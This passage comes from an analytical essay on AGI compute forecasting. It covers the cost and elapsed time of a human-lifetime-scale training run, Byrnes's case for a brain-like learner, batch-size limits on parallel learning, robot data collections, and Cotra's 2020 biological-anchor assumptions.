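A startup could pay for the run if the factor is 1, but only the richest companies could if it is 1,000. At 30,000, there is no overhang on a cluster of this size. The cost also depends on the brain's processing rate, so the figure in the first row would fall to $21,000 if the rate is 1e13 FLOP/s instead of 1e15, or rise to $210 million if it is 1e17.

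### Running copies after training

Developers could copy a trained learner as many times as they liked. Each copy working at human speed needs 1e15 FLOP/s, or 2.5 H100s, which cost $7.50 an hour. The cluster in the table could run 40,000 copies. Running around the clock, they could work as many hours as about 170,000 people working 40-hour weeks.

Training for one lifetime takes as much compute as running one copy for 32 years, so a developer whose cluster finishes the training in two weeks can then run about 800 copies on it. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) points out that the ratio of training compute to running compute is very different for language models. Raising a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of the engineer's work, whereas he cites an estimate from Karnofsky that the ratio for AI might be several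 hundred million. By that estimate, a company that could barely afford to train such a model could use the same compute to run hundreds of millions of copies for a year. A brain-like learner would take much less compute to train, but its developer would start with fewer copies.

### Memory and bandwidth

The hardware also has to store the network and read it quickly enough. If each of the brain's 1e14 synapses takes one byte, the network takes 100 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storage alone takes 1,250 chips, 500 times as many as are needed to supply the FLOP/s. A cluster of 100,000 chips could hold only 80 separate networks.

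Identical copies can share one set of parameters, which would bring the number back to 40,000. But agents that keep learning from their own experience soon have different parameters. Unless developers find a compact way to store the differences, memory will limit the number of these agents far more than FLOP/s will.

Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads from memory, is a separate problem. One commenter on Byrnes's 2023 essay pointed out that graphics chips reach their advertised FLOP/s only when they multiply large, dense blocks of numbers, because they can then use each number many times after reading it. Running a single brain-like network might require reading about one byte for every FLOP. Byrnes assumes the brain's work takes 1e14 FLOP/s, a tenth of Carlsmith's central figure. Even at that rate, reading one byte per FLOP would require 100 times the bandwidth of an RTX 4090,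 a high-end gaming card, or about 30 times that of an H100. If the same limit applied throughout training, a lifetime would take about 8 million H100-hours and cost $25 million. Developers could reduce the time and cost by processing many experiences at once with the same parameters, if the learning algorithm allows it.

The commenter added that each neuron connects to only a small fraction of its neighbours, so a chip designed for dense blocks would spend most of its time multiplying by zero. Simulating the brain that way would take about 1e17 FLOP/s, and simulating a lifetime would cost $210 million.

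Byrnes thinks the network could be far smaller than the synapse count suggests. He guesses that about a tenth of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, stores the kind of knowledge found in language models, such as vocabulary and celebrity gossip. He also guesses that GPT-3, which might compress to 100 gigabytes, holds 100 times as much of this knowledge as a person does. By these estimates, a tenth of the cortex needs one gigabyte and the whole cortex needs ten. An RTX 4090 could read ten gigabytes 100 times a second. Byrnes later raised his limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He says this barely affects his conclusions, but 100 gigabytes would not fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory.

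His critics replied that the amount of information in a network doesn't determine how large an efficient network must be. The same edge detector may have to operate in thousands of places across the visual field. Storing it once saves space, but then it has to process those places in turn, or each chip needs its own copy. Byrnes answered that if the brain used extra synapses to save computation, it should do more thinking per FLOP than GPT-3, and by his estimate it does about ten times less. The commenter estimated that the two were roughly equal, so the comparison is inconclusive.

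Spare capacity could also explain how the brain learns from so little data. Byrnes came to accept part of this point. He suggests that a large network can track a huge number of unlikely hypotheses in case evidence for one of them builds up, and that developers can compress the network once learning is finished. Compression would help someone running a finished model, but it would help much less with an agent that never stops learning. However, Byrnes guesses that tracking these hypotheses accounts for under 1% of the brain's spikes across synapses.

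Even with the less favourable figures for bandwidth and sparse connections, a large AI company could afford a lifetime-scale run. But memory and bandwidth limits could rule out training on a single gaming card and greatly reduce how many independent learners a cluster can run.

### Byrnes's case for an overhang

In 2021 Byrnes asked what would follow if Cotra had given the lifetime anchor too little weight. He started from four assumptions:

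1. Human intelligence has a "secret sauce", and it looks like a learning algorithm.
2. That algorithm differs fundamentally from deep neural networks, and not just in architecture.
3. People could understand it, but nobody knows yet how it works.
4. Researchers will eventually work it out and use it to build transformative AI.

He concluded that it was plausible (a probability above about 25%) that training would cost less than $10 million and that the method would be in wide industrial use within ten years of the discovery.

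The cost follows from Cotra's figure of about $10 million for 1e24 FLOP in 2019 and Byrnes's expectation that the inefficiency factor would be well below 1 once engineers had refined the algorithm. For the ten years, Byrnes started with the seven years deep learning took to get from AlexNet, the image classifier that made neural networks popular in 2012, to GPT-2, a language model with more than a billion parameters. He thought a new method would need only three to six years for similar progress, because much of the money, expertise and hardware already existed. He allowed up to five more for training. He expected one or two full-length runs and many smaller studies to be enough, because OpenAI had trained GPT-3 at full size only once, after choosing its settings on smaller models.

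A commenter objected that the conclusion depended mostly on the assumptions. Byrnes replied that he was arguing only that the conclusion followed from them, and that he had said at the outset he didn't exactly believe them. The third assumption is especially important. If the algorithm is too complicated for people to understand, he wrote, developers would need an automated search to find it, and the compute required would be much more uncertain.

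Byrnes took a stronger position in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), predicting that language models will never become AGI and that a different method will. He expects this method to exploit a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and he cites the human cortex as proof that such a core exists. He expects training from random parameters to take a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. His reference point is GPT-4, at 2e25 FLOP, so his estimate is 2e22 FLOP, a fiftieth of the raw lifetime total. That would cost about $42,000 on H100s.

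Byrnes also guesses that one gaming card would be enough for training. An RTX 4090 running at its full 8.3e13 FLOP/s would take over seven years to perform 2e22 FLOP, so his guess implies either that training could take that long or that it would need less than 2e22 FLOP. In practice, he expects researchers to use at least ten H100s or so. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train AGI, and knowing where the large data centres are would help governments only a little.

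In 2023, Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC could run a human-level AGI at human speed, some years after its invention. At the time, the median estimate from 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus was 3e17 FLOP/s, about 3,000 times his, although their question used a lower standard for AGI. Byrnes suspected that many of them were assuming no important new algorithms. His estimate assumes there will be one, and no one can check it until that algorithm exists.

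### Why cheap compute hasn't produced AGI

Cotra objected to low compute estimates, arguing that some company would already have built transformative AI if it cost so little. Byrnes replies that nobody can run an algorithm that nobody has discovered. But companies have had strong reasons to look for such an algorithm, so this reply needs an explanation of why they haven't found one.

A valuable idea can be hard to find even if it is simple in hindsight. Byrnes admits that people rarely overlook a very profitable invention for long, but he gives a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. The suitcase is a weak comparison, because few people were working on luggage, while thousands of well-funded researchers are working on AI. His better example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that mathematicians have long tried and failed to prove despite a $1 million prize.

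Researchers have also had little time to look for such algorithms with adequate hardware. A commenter on the 2025 essay estimated that 3e23 FLOP, which might be a human lifetime's worth, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. At those prices, 1e24 FLOP would cost roughly $700,000 and $100,000. A research programme with $100 million for compute could have paid for ten lifetime runs of that size in 2019. At the commenter's prices, it could pay for about 150 in 2025 and 1,000 in 2030. If researchers discover such algorithms mainly by experimenting at full scale, they have barely started. For this reason, the commenter put most of the lifetime anchor's probability within the next ten years, but thought that the argument alone shouldn't raise anyone's probability of AGI in that time above about 25%.

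Another commenter was unconvinced because neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its central algorithm. Cheap compute helps researchers test ideas, but it may not help much if they have no good ideas to test.

Past training runs are also only weak evidence against an AGI algorithm that needs little compute. Meta's Llama run alone used about 36 lifetimes of FLOP, but all of it went into a language model, so its failure to reach AGI is almost no evidence about a method that no one has tried.

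### The cost of experiments

The $2.1 million covers one successful run but not the failed runs before it. The cost of those failures depends on whether researchers can recognise a good learning algorithm in a small test. A network 1% the size of a brain, trained for 1% of a lifetime, needs about 1e20 FLOP and costs around $200, so ten thousand of these tests cost as much as one full run. If only full runs are informative, a thousand attempts would cost $2.1 billion and a million would cost $2.1 trillion.

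The history of language models suggests that small-scale tests can miss much of the benefit of better algorithms. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested key innovations from those years in small models and could account for less than a factor of ten. Their *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* explains that most of the improvement came from innovations whose advantage grows with the compute used. Epoch AI likewise found that the innovations with the largest benefit for DeepSeek work best at large scale.

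Until 2022, developers trained language models that were too large for the amount of text they used. In a 2026 essay, Byrnes suspects that they took so long to notice partly because the mistake mattered little in small models, and finding it required many large, expensive runs. A brain-like algorithm could be overlooked in a similar way, because it might do no better than an ordinary network in a cheap test, and researchers would then drop it.

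How far this pattern extends to other methods is uncertain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the pattern as weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is a poor guide to future progress. Byrnes expects experiments on a brain-like learner to be much easier because each full run would need little compute. At his figure of $42,000 per run, $2.1 billion would pay for 50,000 runs.

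His appeal to GPT-3 is less persuasive. OpenAI could extrapolate from small models because it already had a method that improved predictably with size. Researchers looking for a new method have no such trend, so the expensive failures are likely to come before they find a method whose results they can extrapolate.

### Inefficient first versions

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made the most detailed reply to *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects researchers to build weaker versions of any new method before they have the complete one. An early version might need 1,000 times a human lifetime's compute to match top experts, while already beating them at some tasks. Researchers would then need considerable time to make it as efficient as the brain. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligent system on a gaming card, someone with a much larger cluster would have trained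 a system that could automate much of AI research.

At 1,000 lifetimes, the first version costs about $2.1 billion and occupies 100,000 H100s for nine or ten months. That hardware exists too, but only a few companies have it. On Greenblatt's view, those companies therefore have a hardware overhang, and everyone else would have to wait for better algorithms or cheaper chips.

Byrnes thinks the wait would be short. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he estimates that careful engineering might eventually make a hasty first version 20 times more efficient on given hardware. Most of that gain would come early, and after many months perhaps a threefold improvement would remain. He expects little beyond that, because a chip can't exceed 100% of its capacity. He infers from language models that researchers quickly approach the limits of a given method. He estimates that changes to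 the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer design itself, have improved training efficiency less than tenfold.

He checks this against Karpathy's nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, and Karpathy spent $73 on nanochat, a 600-fold reduction in seven years. Byrnes offers one plausible breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
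|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Engineering for specific hardware | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |

A learner that gets its knowledge from its own experience would not benefit from better human text, and hardware savings don't reduce the FLOP it needs. The other two factors multiply to 12.5, so a brain-like learner that started out 1,000 times less efficient than a person and improved by that much in seven years would still be 80 times less efficient. Byrnes would probably object that it would not start so far behind. But the small gains in language models show only that developers got close to the limit of that method, which is far less efficient than the brain, and not that the first version of another method would be close to the brain's efficiency. Byrnes calls the comparison fairly weak evidence and says he has no experience training language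 models.

### Reproducing the brain's inherited structure

A developer who understood the brain's learning algorithm would still need the starting structure that evolution gave the brain. Byrnes expects a small team to use trial and error to find which parts of that structure matter. He describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random connections and consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Humans use the cortex for science and computing, which evolution never selected for, so he doubts that it contains much machinery for particular tasks.

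Neuroscientists don't agree on what the six layers of the cortex do, and Byrnes himself calls the existing simulations unimpressive toys. One commenter thought the more important gap might be that language models have no equivalent of the older parts of the brain outside the cortex. If those parts supply the drives that make an animal explore, a system that copied only the cortex would lack something it needs to learn from experience.

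Another commenter argued that evolution improves a design in small steps, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many innovations, perhaps 20, that were each hard to discover and useful when they appeared. A third replied that people who copy a finished machine need not retrace those steps. For example, a steam engine reassembled piece by piece may not work at all until the last piece is in place.

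If researchers could find 20 innovations one at a time, with 100 full-length trials for each, they would need 2,000 lifetimes of compute, or about $4 billion. If instead each innovation had ten possible versions and nothing worked until all 20 were right, trying all 1e20 combinations for a lifetime each would take 1e44 FLOP, a thousand times the evolution anchor. Researchers could avoid most of that search if they learned from neuroscience which versions the brain uses, or if they could tell from partial successes that they were getting closer.

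## Checking elapsed time and real-world interaction

A learner needs time to gather experience as well as compute to process it. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would perform 1e24 FLOP in 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours. The corresponding 32 years of human life last 1e9 seconds, so the cluster would have to go through a lifetime of experience 40,000 times faster than a person. Whether this is possible depends on how much of the learning has to happen in sequence, how fast the environment runs, and how long the learner waits for feedback on its performance.

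A simple formula combines these into wall-clock time, which is elapsed real time:

$$T = N \times \left(\frac{d}{s} + c\right)$$

*N* is the number of successive updates to the learner's parameters. *d* is how long the learner must act and wait, at normal speed, to get the feedback for its next update. *s* is how many times faster than real time the learner and its environment run, and *c* is the time the chips take to compute an update. Extra chips reduce *c* and may reduce *N* by letting many copies of the learner gather experience at once, but they can increase *s* only if the environment is a computer program.

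### Pooling what copies learn

One copy of a brain-sized network probably couldn't run 40,000 times faster than a person. Cotra expected a model working at human speed to need between 0.1 and 10 passes through its network each second. At ten passes a second, a 40,000-fold speed-up leaves 2.5 microseconds for each pass. The network would fill more than a thousand H100s, and its layers have to run one after another, so the signals between chips alone would probably use up that time.

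Smaller speed-ups are more realistic. Cotra thought training with long horizons would take too long without thousands of passes per second. She imagined a model spending a few subjective years on a theorem or a novel while a few hours passed in the real world.

The cluster could also run 40,000 copies at human speed for seven hours each. Together they would have 1e9 seconds of experience, but that equals one life only if a single learner can absorb what all the copies learned.

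In 2021 Byrnes estimated that a lifetime-scale run would take about 140 days, which is about 80 seconds of life per second of real time. AlphaStar had used 1e23 FLOP in 14 days, and a lifetime-scale run would need ten times as much compute, so at the same rate it would take ten times as long. The estimate assumes that a brain-like algorithm would divide among chips as easily as AlphaStar did.

Byrnes also considered a less favourable comparison, based on how fast supercomputers pass messages. By that measure, the machines of 2015 couldn't quite keep up with one brain in real time. He thought this was too pessimistic because most of the brain's connections are short and would stay within one chip. He calculated that only about a thousandth of messages would travel between chips.

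A commenter thought Byrnes was worrying about the wrong thing. AlphaZero trained in hours because hundreds or thousands of copies played at a reasonable speed, so no single game had to be especially fast. Harder and more varied tasks allow even more copies, so the commenter expected AGI training to use as much parallel hardware as anyone could supply.

In reply, Byrnes imagined developers making ten copies of a model with the mind of an eight-year-old. For an hour, each copy does something different, such as reading a book about trucks, watching a programme about baking or building a sandcastle in virtual reality. He asked whether the developers could then combine everything the copies learned into one model that is no worse than if it had done all ten things in turn. His original post had assumed, as the worst case, that they couldn't, although he doubted this himself.

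The commenter answered that animals aren't evidence either way, because they can't split into copies and merge again even if their learning algorithm would allow it. More data should also improve almost any estimate of how to change a network. In one study of image recognition, a network needed 3,000 updates when each update used all the training data, compared with 117,000 when each used a small sample. With unlimited chips, using all the data would make training 39 times faster.

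Byrnes agreed that parallel experience would be useful, but he didn't know whether it would shorten 30 years of sequential learning to 15, 5 or 2 years. Some lessons have to come in order, as multiplication has to come before nonabelian cohomology, an advanced branch of mathematics.

Large-batch training supports the commenter's view for artificial networks, but it doesn't fully answer the ten-copies question. In standard training, all copies start with the same parameters, pool their proposed changes and continue from the same updated parameters. Copies that learned separately for a year would develop different parameters, and averaging those could destroy what each copy had learned. Frequent pooling avoids this problem but keeps *N* high.

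### How much parallel experience is useful

Each copy calculates a gradient from its own experience. The gradient is the direction in which the parameters should change to improve performance. The computer pools the copies' experience by averaging their gradients to make one update, and the experience used for that update is called a batch. A gradient from one example is mostly noise, so averaging helps a lot at first, but once the average is accurate, adding more copies wastes compute.

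To predict where that happens, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, used the gradient noise scale. Its simplest form is

$$B_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}$$

where tr(*Σ*) is the total variance of the gradients from single examples and |*G*| is the length of the true gradient. A high value means that individual examples disagree a lot, so a large batch is worth having. In their model, a run with batch size *B* needs *S* updates and *E* examples to reach a given performance:

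$$S = S_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right) \qquad E = E_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right)$$

The critical batch size, *B*<sub>crit</sub>, should be close to the noise scale. At that size, training takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum data. A batch ten times larger reduces the updates to 1.1 times the minimum but raises the data to 11 times the minimum.

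In tests by McCandlish and colleagues on image, language and game-playing tasks, the noise scale usually predicted the critical batch size to within an order of magnitude. The critical size ranged from 20 images, for a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures, to over ten million observations, for full five-player Dota 2. The Dota figure is less certain because the researchers lacked the resources to train that agent at a range of batch sizes. They expected larger values for tasks with rare rewards or long horizons.

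The formula shows how strongly the critical batch size affects a lifetime-scale run. Suppose the learner needs at least 1e9 seconds of experience, each copy runs for an hour at human speed between updates, and updates take no time to compute. The table shows the results if developers use the critical batch size, which doubles the total experience to 2e9 seconds.

| Critical batch (seconds of experience) | Copies | Updates | Elapsed time |
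|---|---|---|---|
| 1e4 | ~3 | 200,000 | 23 years |
| 1e6 | ~280 | 2,000 | 83 days |
| 1e8 | ~28,000 | 20 | 20 hours |

If a Dota agent makes about eight observations a second, ten million observations take 1.3 million seconds of play, which is close to the middle row. The last row would require a mind to form in 20 updates, and no present method comes close to that. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens in batches of up to a few million, so it took roughly 100,000 updates. At one update per hour of experience, a learner that needed that many would take 11 years at human speed or six weeks at 100 times human speed.

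Research on language models suggests that a long training run can use larger batches than a short one. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical batch size grows mainly with the amount of data and hardly at all with network size. A lifetime of data might therefore allow more parallel learning, though a brain-sized network by itself wouldn't. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports that the critical batch size begins near zero, rises quickly and then levels off, which makes the start of training harder to parallelize. Increasing the batch size as training proceeded reduced the number of updates by 43%.

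Reinforcement learning also has limits on how far larger batches help. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a language model with 30 billion parameters on maths problems, with eight answers to each problem. The model learned about as much from each answer as batches grew from 64 to 1,024 problems per update, so larger batches needed proportionally fewer updates. This no longer held at 2,048 and 4,096 problems. Li and colleagues adjusted only the learning rate (the size of each update) for each batch size, so better tuning might extend the range. *Two Clocks* (2026) finds that the critical batch size falls as the learning rate rises.

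Longer tasks can make more parallel experience worthwhile, but only because each attempt is less informative. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) prove an upper bound on the noise scale that grows in proportion to the number of actions in a task, if the final reward has a fixed range and the true gradient doesn't shrink. They also compared two ways of learning to balance a simulated pendulum, one using only the final reward and the other relying heavily on learned predictions of that reward. The method using only the final reward began to outperform the other at a batch of four attempts when each attempt had five actions, 256 attempts when it had 25, and 65,536 when it had 200. Parallel copies can therefore save time on long tasks, but the developer has to run many more attempts.

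Communication between chips shouldn't prevent a run of 1e24 FLOP if the learner resembles present networks. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) estimates that moving data starts to slow down H100 clusters in runs above 1e28 FLOP, and that delays make runs above 1e31 FLOP infeasible with existing techniques. A lifetime run with an inefficiency factor of 30,000 would need 3e28 FLOP, three times the level at which the slowdown starts. Cotra's short-horizon anchor is at the 1e31 limit.

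### Environments that run in real time

A model can process text as fast as its chips allow, and a developer can run thousands of copies of a game or a proof checker at once. But a model that learns through robots, laboratories or markets has to wait for real events, such as an egg boiling, even if it thinks 1,000 times faster than a person.

The real world also keeps moving while a learner computes. Most simulators pause until the agent chooses its next action, so the agent can alternate between acting and learning. A physical robot that alternates may act on an outdated camera image. In *Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Control of Physical Robots*, Yuan and Mahmood (2022) ran acting and learning at the same time. This worked much better than alternating when learning updates were slow, and their robot learned from scratch to reach for and follow visual targets within two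 hours.

Keen Technologies, an AI company where Sutton is a researcher, has built a robot for longer experiments of this kind. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a camera films an Atari game on a small screen while a robot moves an ordinary joystick. The game keeps running while the agent chooses an action. The system costs under $1,000 and takes about 165 milliseconds to respond, similar to a person's reaction time.

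The agent started without human data or practice in a simulator and learned six games, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, for five and a half hours each. It improved on all of them, and the results were consistent over four or five repeats. The experiments ran for 145 hours in total without human intervention. This is good evidence that an agent can learn simple skills directly on a physical device in less than a day. Javed and colleagues report average rewards but don't compare them with human scores, so we can't tell from the results how close the agent came to human skill.

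An agent that learns inefficiently can take years to train in real time. At the robot's 30 frames a second, the 200 million steps per game in DiscoRL's Atari tests would take 77 days, and a developer with only one robot would need 12 years to cover 57 games.

### What a fleet of robots could gather

A fleet of robots can shorten the elapsed time if the robots learn from one another. A lifetime of 1e9 seconds is about 278,000 hours, which 1,000 robots working around the clock would collect in 12 days. Excluding sleep, at 16 waking hours a day, leaves 185,000 hours, or eight days for the fleet.

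The 12-day figure assumes that an hour of experience on one robot is as useful to every other robot as an hour of its own. Javed and colleagues tested part of this assumption by letting agents learn for six hours, then comparing the resulting policies' performance on the same robot and on a second robot of the same design. In all six games, every policy did worse on the second robot. In Pong, the paddle moved the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball.

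Robots may still be able to pool experience. Each policy had learned on one body, and an agent that trained on hundreds of slightly different bodies might learn to adjust to a new one. In a test on two games, agents that continued learning on the second robot improved. A fleet could therefore share most of what it learned while each robot made its own corrections, which would add some time to the 12 days.

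Companies have already collected about a lifetime's worth of data on handling objects. The largest collections include those described in Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* and *GEN-1*, and in announcements by Xiaomi (2026) and Dyna Robotics (2026). *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O’Shei, 2026) describes another, Human-1M.

| Collection | Hours | Lifetimes of 278,000 hours | Type of experience |
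|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-0, Generalist | 270,000 | 1.0 | Handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces |
| GEN-1, Generalist | 500,000 | 1.8 | Real-world data |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, Xiaomi | 100,000, plus over 7,200 on robots | 0.4 | Mostly people using handheld grippers |
| Human-1M, NVIDIA | 1,000,000, with 100,000 public | 3.6 | Video from a person's viewpoint, with hand and head tracking |
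| DYNA-2, Dyna Robotics | Over 1,000,000 | Over 3.6 | Video from a person's viewpoint |

Companies can now collect a lifetime's worth of data in less than a lifetime. The Robot Report notes that GEN-1 came out five months after GEN-0, and Generalist's collection grew by 230,000 hours between the two. At that rate, another lifetime's worth would take six months. Davison reports in *The data gap that's holding back robotics* that the data company Scale AI gathered over 100,000 hours in less than a year, using both remotely operated and autonomous robots.

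The data have produced useful but limited skill. As Xiaomi increased its training data, success in unfamiliar environments rose from about 25% to 75%, according to The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models when training robots*. ETV Bharat's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) gives results on four jobs, including packing phones and loading laundry. With under ten hours of demonstrations for each job, the model succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 40% for the earlier model π0.5. With up to 40 hours, the figures were 85% and 53%.

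These tests may have been small. Every result for a single job is a multiple of 10%, which is consistent with as few as ten attempts, and Xiaomi's score on refilling a printer fell from 70% to 60% when the model had more demonstrations. The overall improvement over π0.5 is still large, but a person who had spent 40 hours refilling printers would rarely fail.

Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 doesn't solve all tasks, and that some tasks need a success rate above 99% to be useful. So a robot model can have more hours of data than a person lives through by age 32 and still lack an adult's reliability with objects. This is evidence against the raw lifetime anchor for present methods. It is weaker evidence against the anchor for a better learner, because these models are also much smaller than a brain. Xiaomi's largest has ten billion parameters, a ten-thousandth of the number of synapses in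 a brain.

The collections are also mostly recorded human demonstrations. A fleet that learned by trial and error would see the results of its own mistakes, which Sutton and Silver consider essential, but it would also break things and need people to reset its surroundings. The 12-day calculation leaves out those interruptions.

### Simulators, video and learned world models

If developers can replace real experience with something faster, *s* can be much larger than 1. Byrnes expected them to train AGI mainly on videos, books and virtual environments, with a little real-world practice at the end. He pointed out that people used to the real world very quickly learn to get around in virtual reality. But virtual reality imitates a world they already know, and a robot can't learn about friction or the feel of an object from a simulator that omits them. The human example is therefore weak evidence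 that learning transfers as easily from simulation to the real world.

Simulation has had some success with physical skills. Cotra cites OpenAI's robot hand, which trained partly in simulation to handle a Rubik's cube, and she thought the same approach could reduce the cost of training robots for factory work. How much real practice a simulated hour can replace depends on how closely the simulator matches the robot. Javed and colleagues suggest training Atari agents for hundreds of millions of simulated frames and then testing them on the physical joystick, but they haven't done it. Their comparison of two nearly identical robots is a reason for caution, because a simulator would probably differ from either robot more than the robots differ from each other.

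Simulator scores are a poor substitute for this test. Xiaomi's model scored 74.5 on one simulated benchmark and 13.9 on another, yet outscored its competitors on both. A high score may therefore reflect an easy benchmark more than an ability that would transfer to a real kitchen.

There is better evidence that training on human video transfers to robots. Dyna Robotics says it pretrained DYNA-2 without any robot data, then adapted it to each machine by training on the robots. With the same robot data in that final stage, increasing the amount of human video raised the success rate on precision manufacturing tasks from 20% to between 80% and 90%. In one case, 13 minutes of data was enough for a pair of robot hands to twist open a bottle cap. These figures come from a press release and need independent confirmation, but holding the robot data fixed was the right way to test transfer.

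O'Shei notes that video of hands doesn't capture joint forces, touch or the limits of a particular robot's wrist. NVIDIA's hand and head tracking makes the movements easier to translate to a robot but doesn't supply the missing forces. For this reason, Hao-Shu Fang, a robotics researcher whom Davison interviewed, included force and touch data in a collection of more than 110,000 robot sequences. The tasks include plugging in USB cables and cutting vegetables, where contact matters most.

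Learned world models could combine the speed of simulators with the realism of video. Some of what Dreamer 4 practised in its learned simulator carried over to Minecraft, but Minecraft is a computer program with exact rules, unlike the physical world. An agent that practises inside a learned model can also exploit the model's errors, so someone has to test its skills in the real environment. For physical work, a reasonable plan is to learn broadly from video, practise in simulation, and save real-world trials for physical contact and small differences between bodies, which neither video nor simulation reproduces well.

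### Waiting for results

Some feedback stays slow even with unlimited robots and perfect pooling. If a learner needs 1,000 successive updates and has to wait a week for the results behind each one, training takes 7,000 days, or about 19 years, however fast its chips are. A thousand copies could run a thousand experiments each week and learn more from every round, but they would still have to wait a week for one round's results before using them in the next.

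Overlapping the rounds saves time. If a new round starts every day, 1,000 week-long rounds finish in under three years. But each round has to start without the results of the six before it, so the learner will repeat some mistakes it would otherwise have avoided.

Developers can also reduce the number of lessons that depend on slow feedback. Cotra described an imaginary agent that must learn to control a complicated body and choose whether to walk left or right. Controlling the body is hard, but feedback comes at once. The reward for choosing the right direction arrives only after 10,000 steps, but the choice is so simple that a handful of these long waits could be enough to learn it. If feedback takes 10,000 steps for one lesson in 1,000 and one step for the rest, the average wait is about 11 steps.

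OpenAI's Dota 2 program, for example, learned with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about 20 minutes. Cotra says it won largely through excellent fast-paced tactics, while its strategy over the whole game was mediocre. Such a short horizon would be less useful for training an AI needed mainly for strategy.

People also learn their jobs from few rounds of slow feedback. A person who runs companies for 30 years sees about 30 sets of annual results, so a learner as efficient as a person can't need 1,000 successive rounds of annual feedback to do the job equally well. Even if developers couldn't speed up its experience or pool experience across copies, that learner would go from a newborn's abilities to adult skill in about 32 years. A less efficient learner needs more attempts, but these take more money and equipment rather than more time if copies can make them simultaneously.

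### Which skills take longest

The main source of delay depends on the kind of work. The update counts in these examples are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a general learner.

| Kind of work | Main limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and programming with automatic checks | Updates that must follow one another | 100,000 updates at one minute each take 69 days |
| Work with people | People respond at human speed | 10,000 updates at one hour each take 14 months |
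| Handling objects | Practice on real bodies | 278,000 hours on 1,000 robots take 12 days with perfect pooling |
| Laboratory science | Length of experiments | 100 rounds of two weeks take nearly four years |
| Running companies | Delay before results | 30 rounds of one year take 30 years |

Many jobs fall near the top of the table. In 2020, Cotra guessed that models trained with short horizons could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of economically valuable work, including customer service, scheduling and routine programming. A customer's call usually lasts a few minutes, and a company can learn from thousands of calls at once.

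Long delays matter most if AGI must master every profession before its release. If it only has to learn a new job as well as a capable adult can, developers could train it on faster tasks and let it learn slower ones on the job. It might begin as a competent but inexperienced manager, and after the first year its copies could compare results from thousands of companies.

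## Turning the estimates into dates

To date an anchor, a forecaster looks for the year in which the largest affordable training run reaches it. The effective compute available in a given year is

$$E = S \times F \times A$$

where *S* is the money spent on the largest run, *F* is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and *A* is how many times less compute the algorithms of that year need than those of 2020. Multiplying by *A* puts the run in the same terms as Cotra's anchors, which assume 2020 algorithms. Suppose a company spends $1 billion at 4e17 FLOP per dollar, which buys 4e26 FLOP. If algorithms need a tenth of the compute they needed in 2020, the run is worth 4e27 FLOP in 2020 terms, a little under half of Cotra's 1e28 for the lifetime anchor.

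Cotra combined her six anchors into one probability distribution. Her probability that transformative AI would be affordable by a given year was roughly the share of that distribution below the amount of compute available by then. She used the date it becomes affordable as a stand-in for the date it arrives. She told AXRP podcast host Filan that transformative AI could arrive sooner if several specialised models together had a transformative effect, or later if developers lacked the right data or training environments.

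### Cotra's assumptions in 2020

Cotra expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion. According to Epoch AI, she assumed spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She also assumed the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and level off after improving by six orders of magnitude.

She gave each anchor its own rate of algorithmic progress and its own limit on that progress. The more compute an anchor required, the more room she thought researchers had to reduce it.

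| Anchor | Requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Time to halve it | Largest possible reduction | Requirement by 2100 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | ~1e28 | 3.5 years | 100-fold | ~1e26 |
| Short horizon | ~1e31 | 3 years | 100-fold | ~3e29 |
| Genome | ~3e33 | 3 years | 1,000-fold | ~3e30 |
| Medium horizon | ~3e34 | 2 years | 1,000-fold | ~3e31 |
| Long horizon | ~1e38 | 2 years | 10,000-fold | ~1e34 |
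| Evolution | ~1e41 | 2 years | 100,000-fold | ~1e36 |

(A hundredfold reduction from 1e31 is 1e29, so the short-horizon figures are evidently rounded.)

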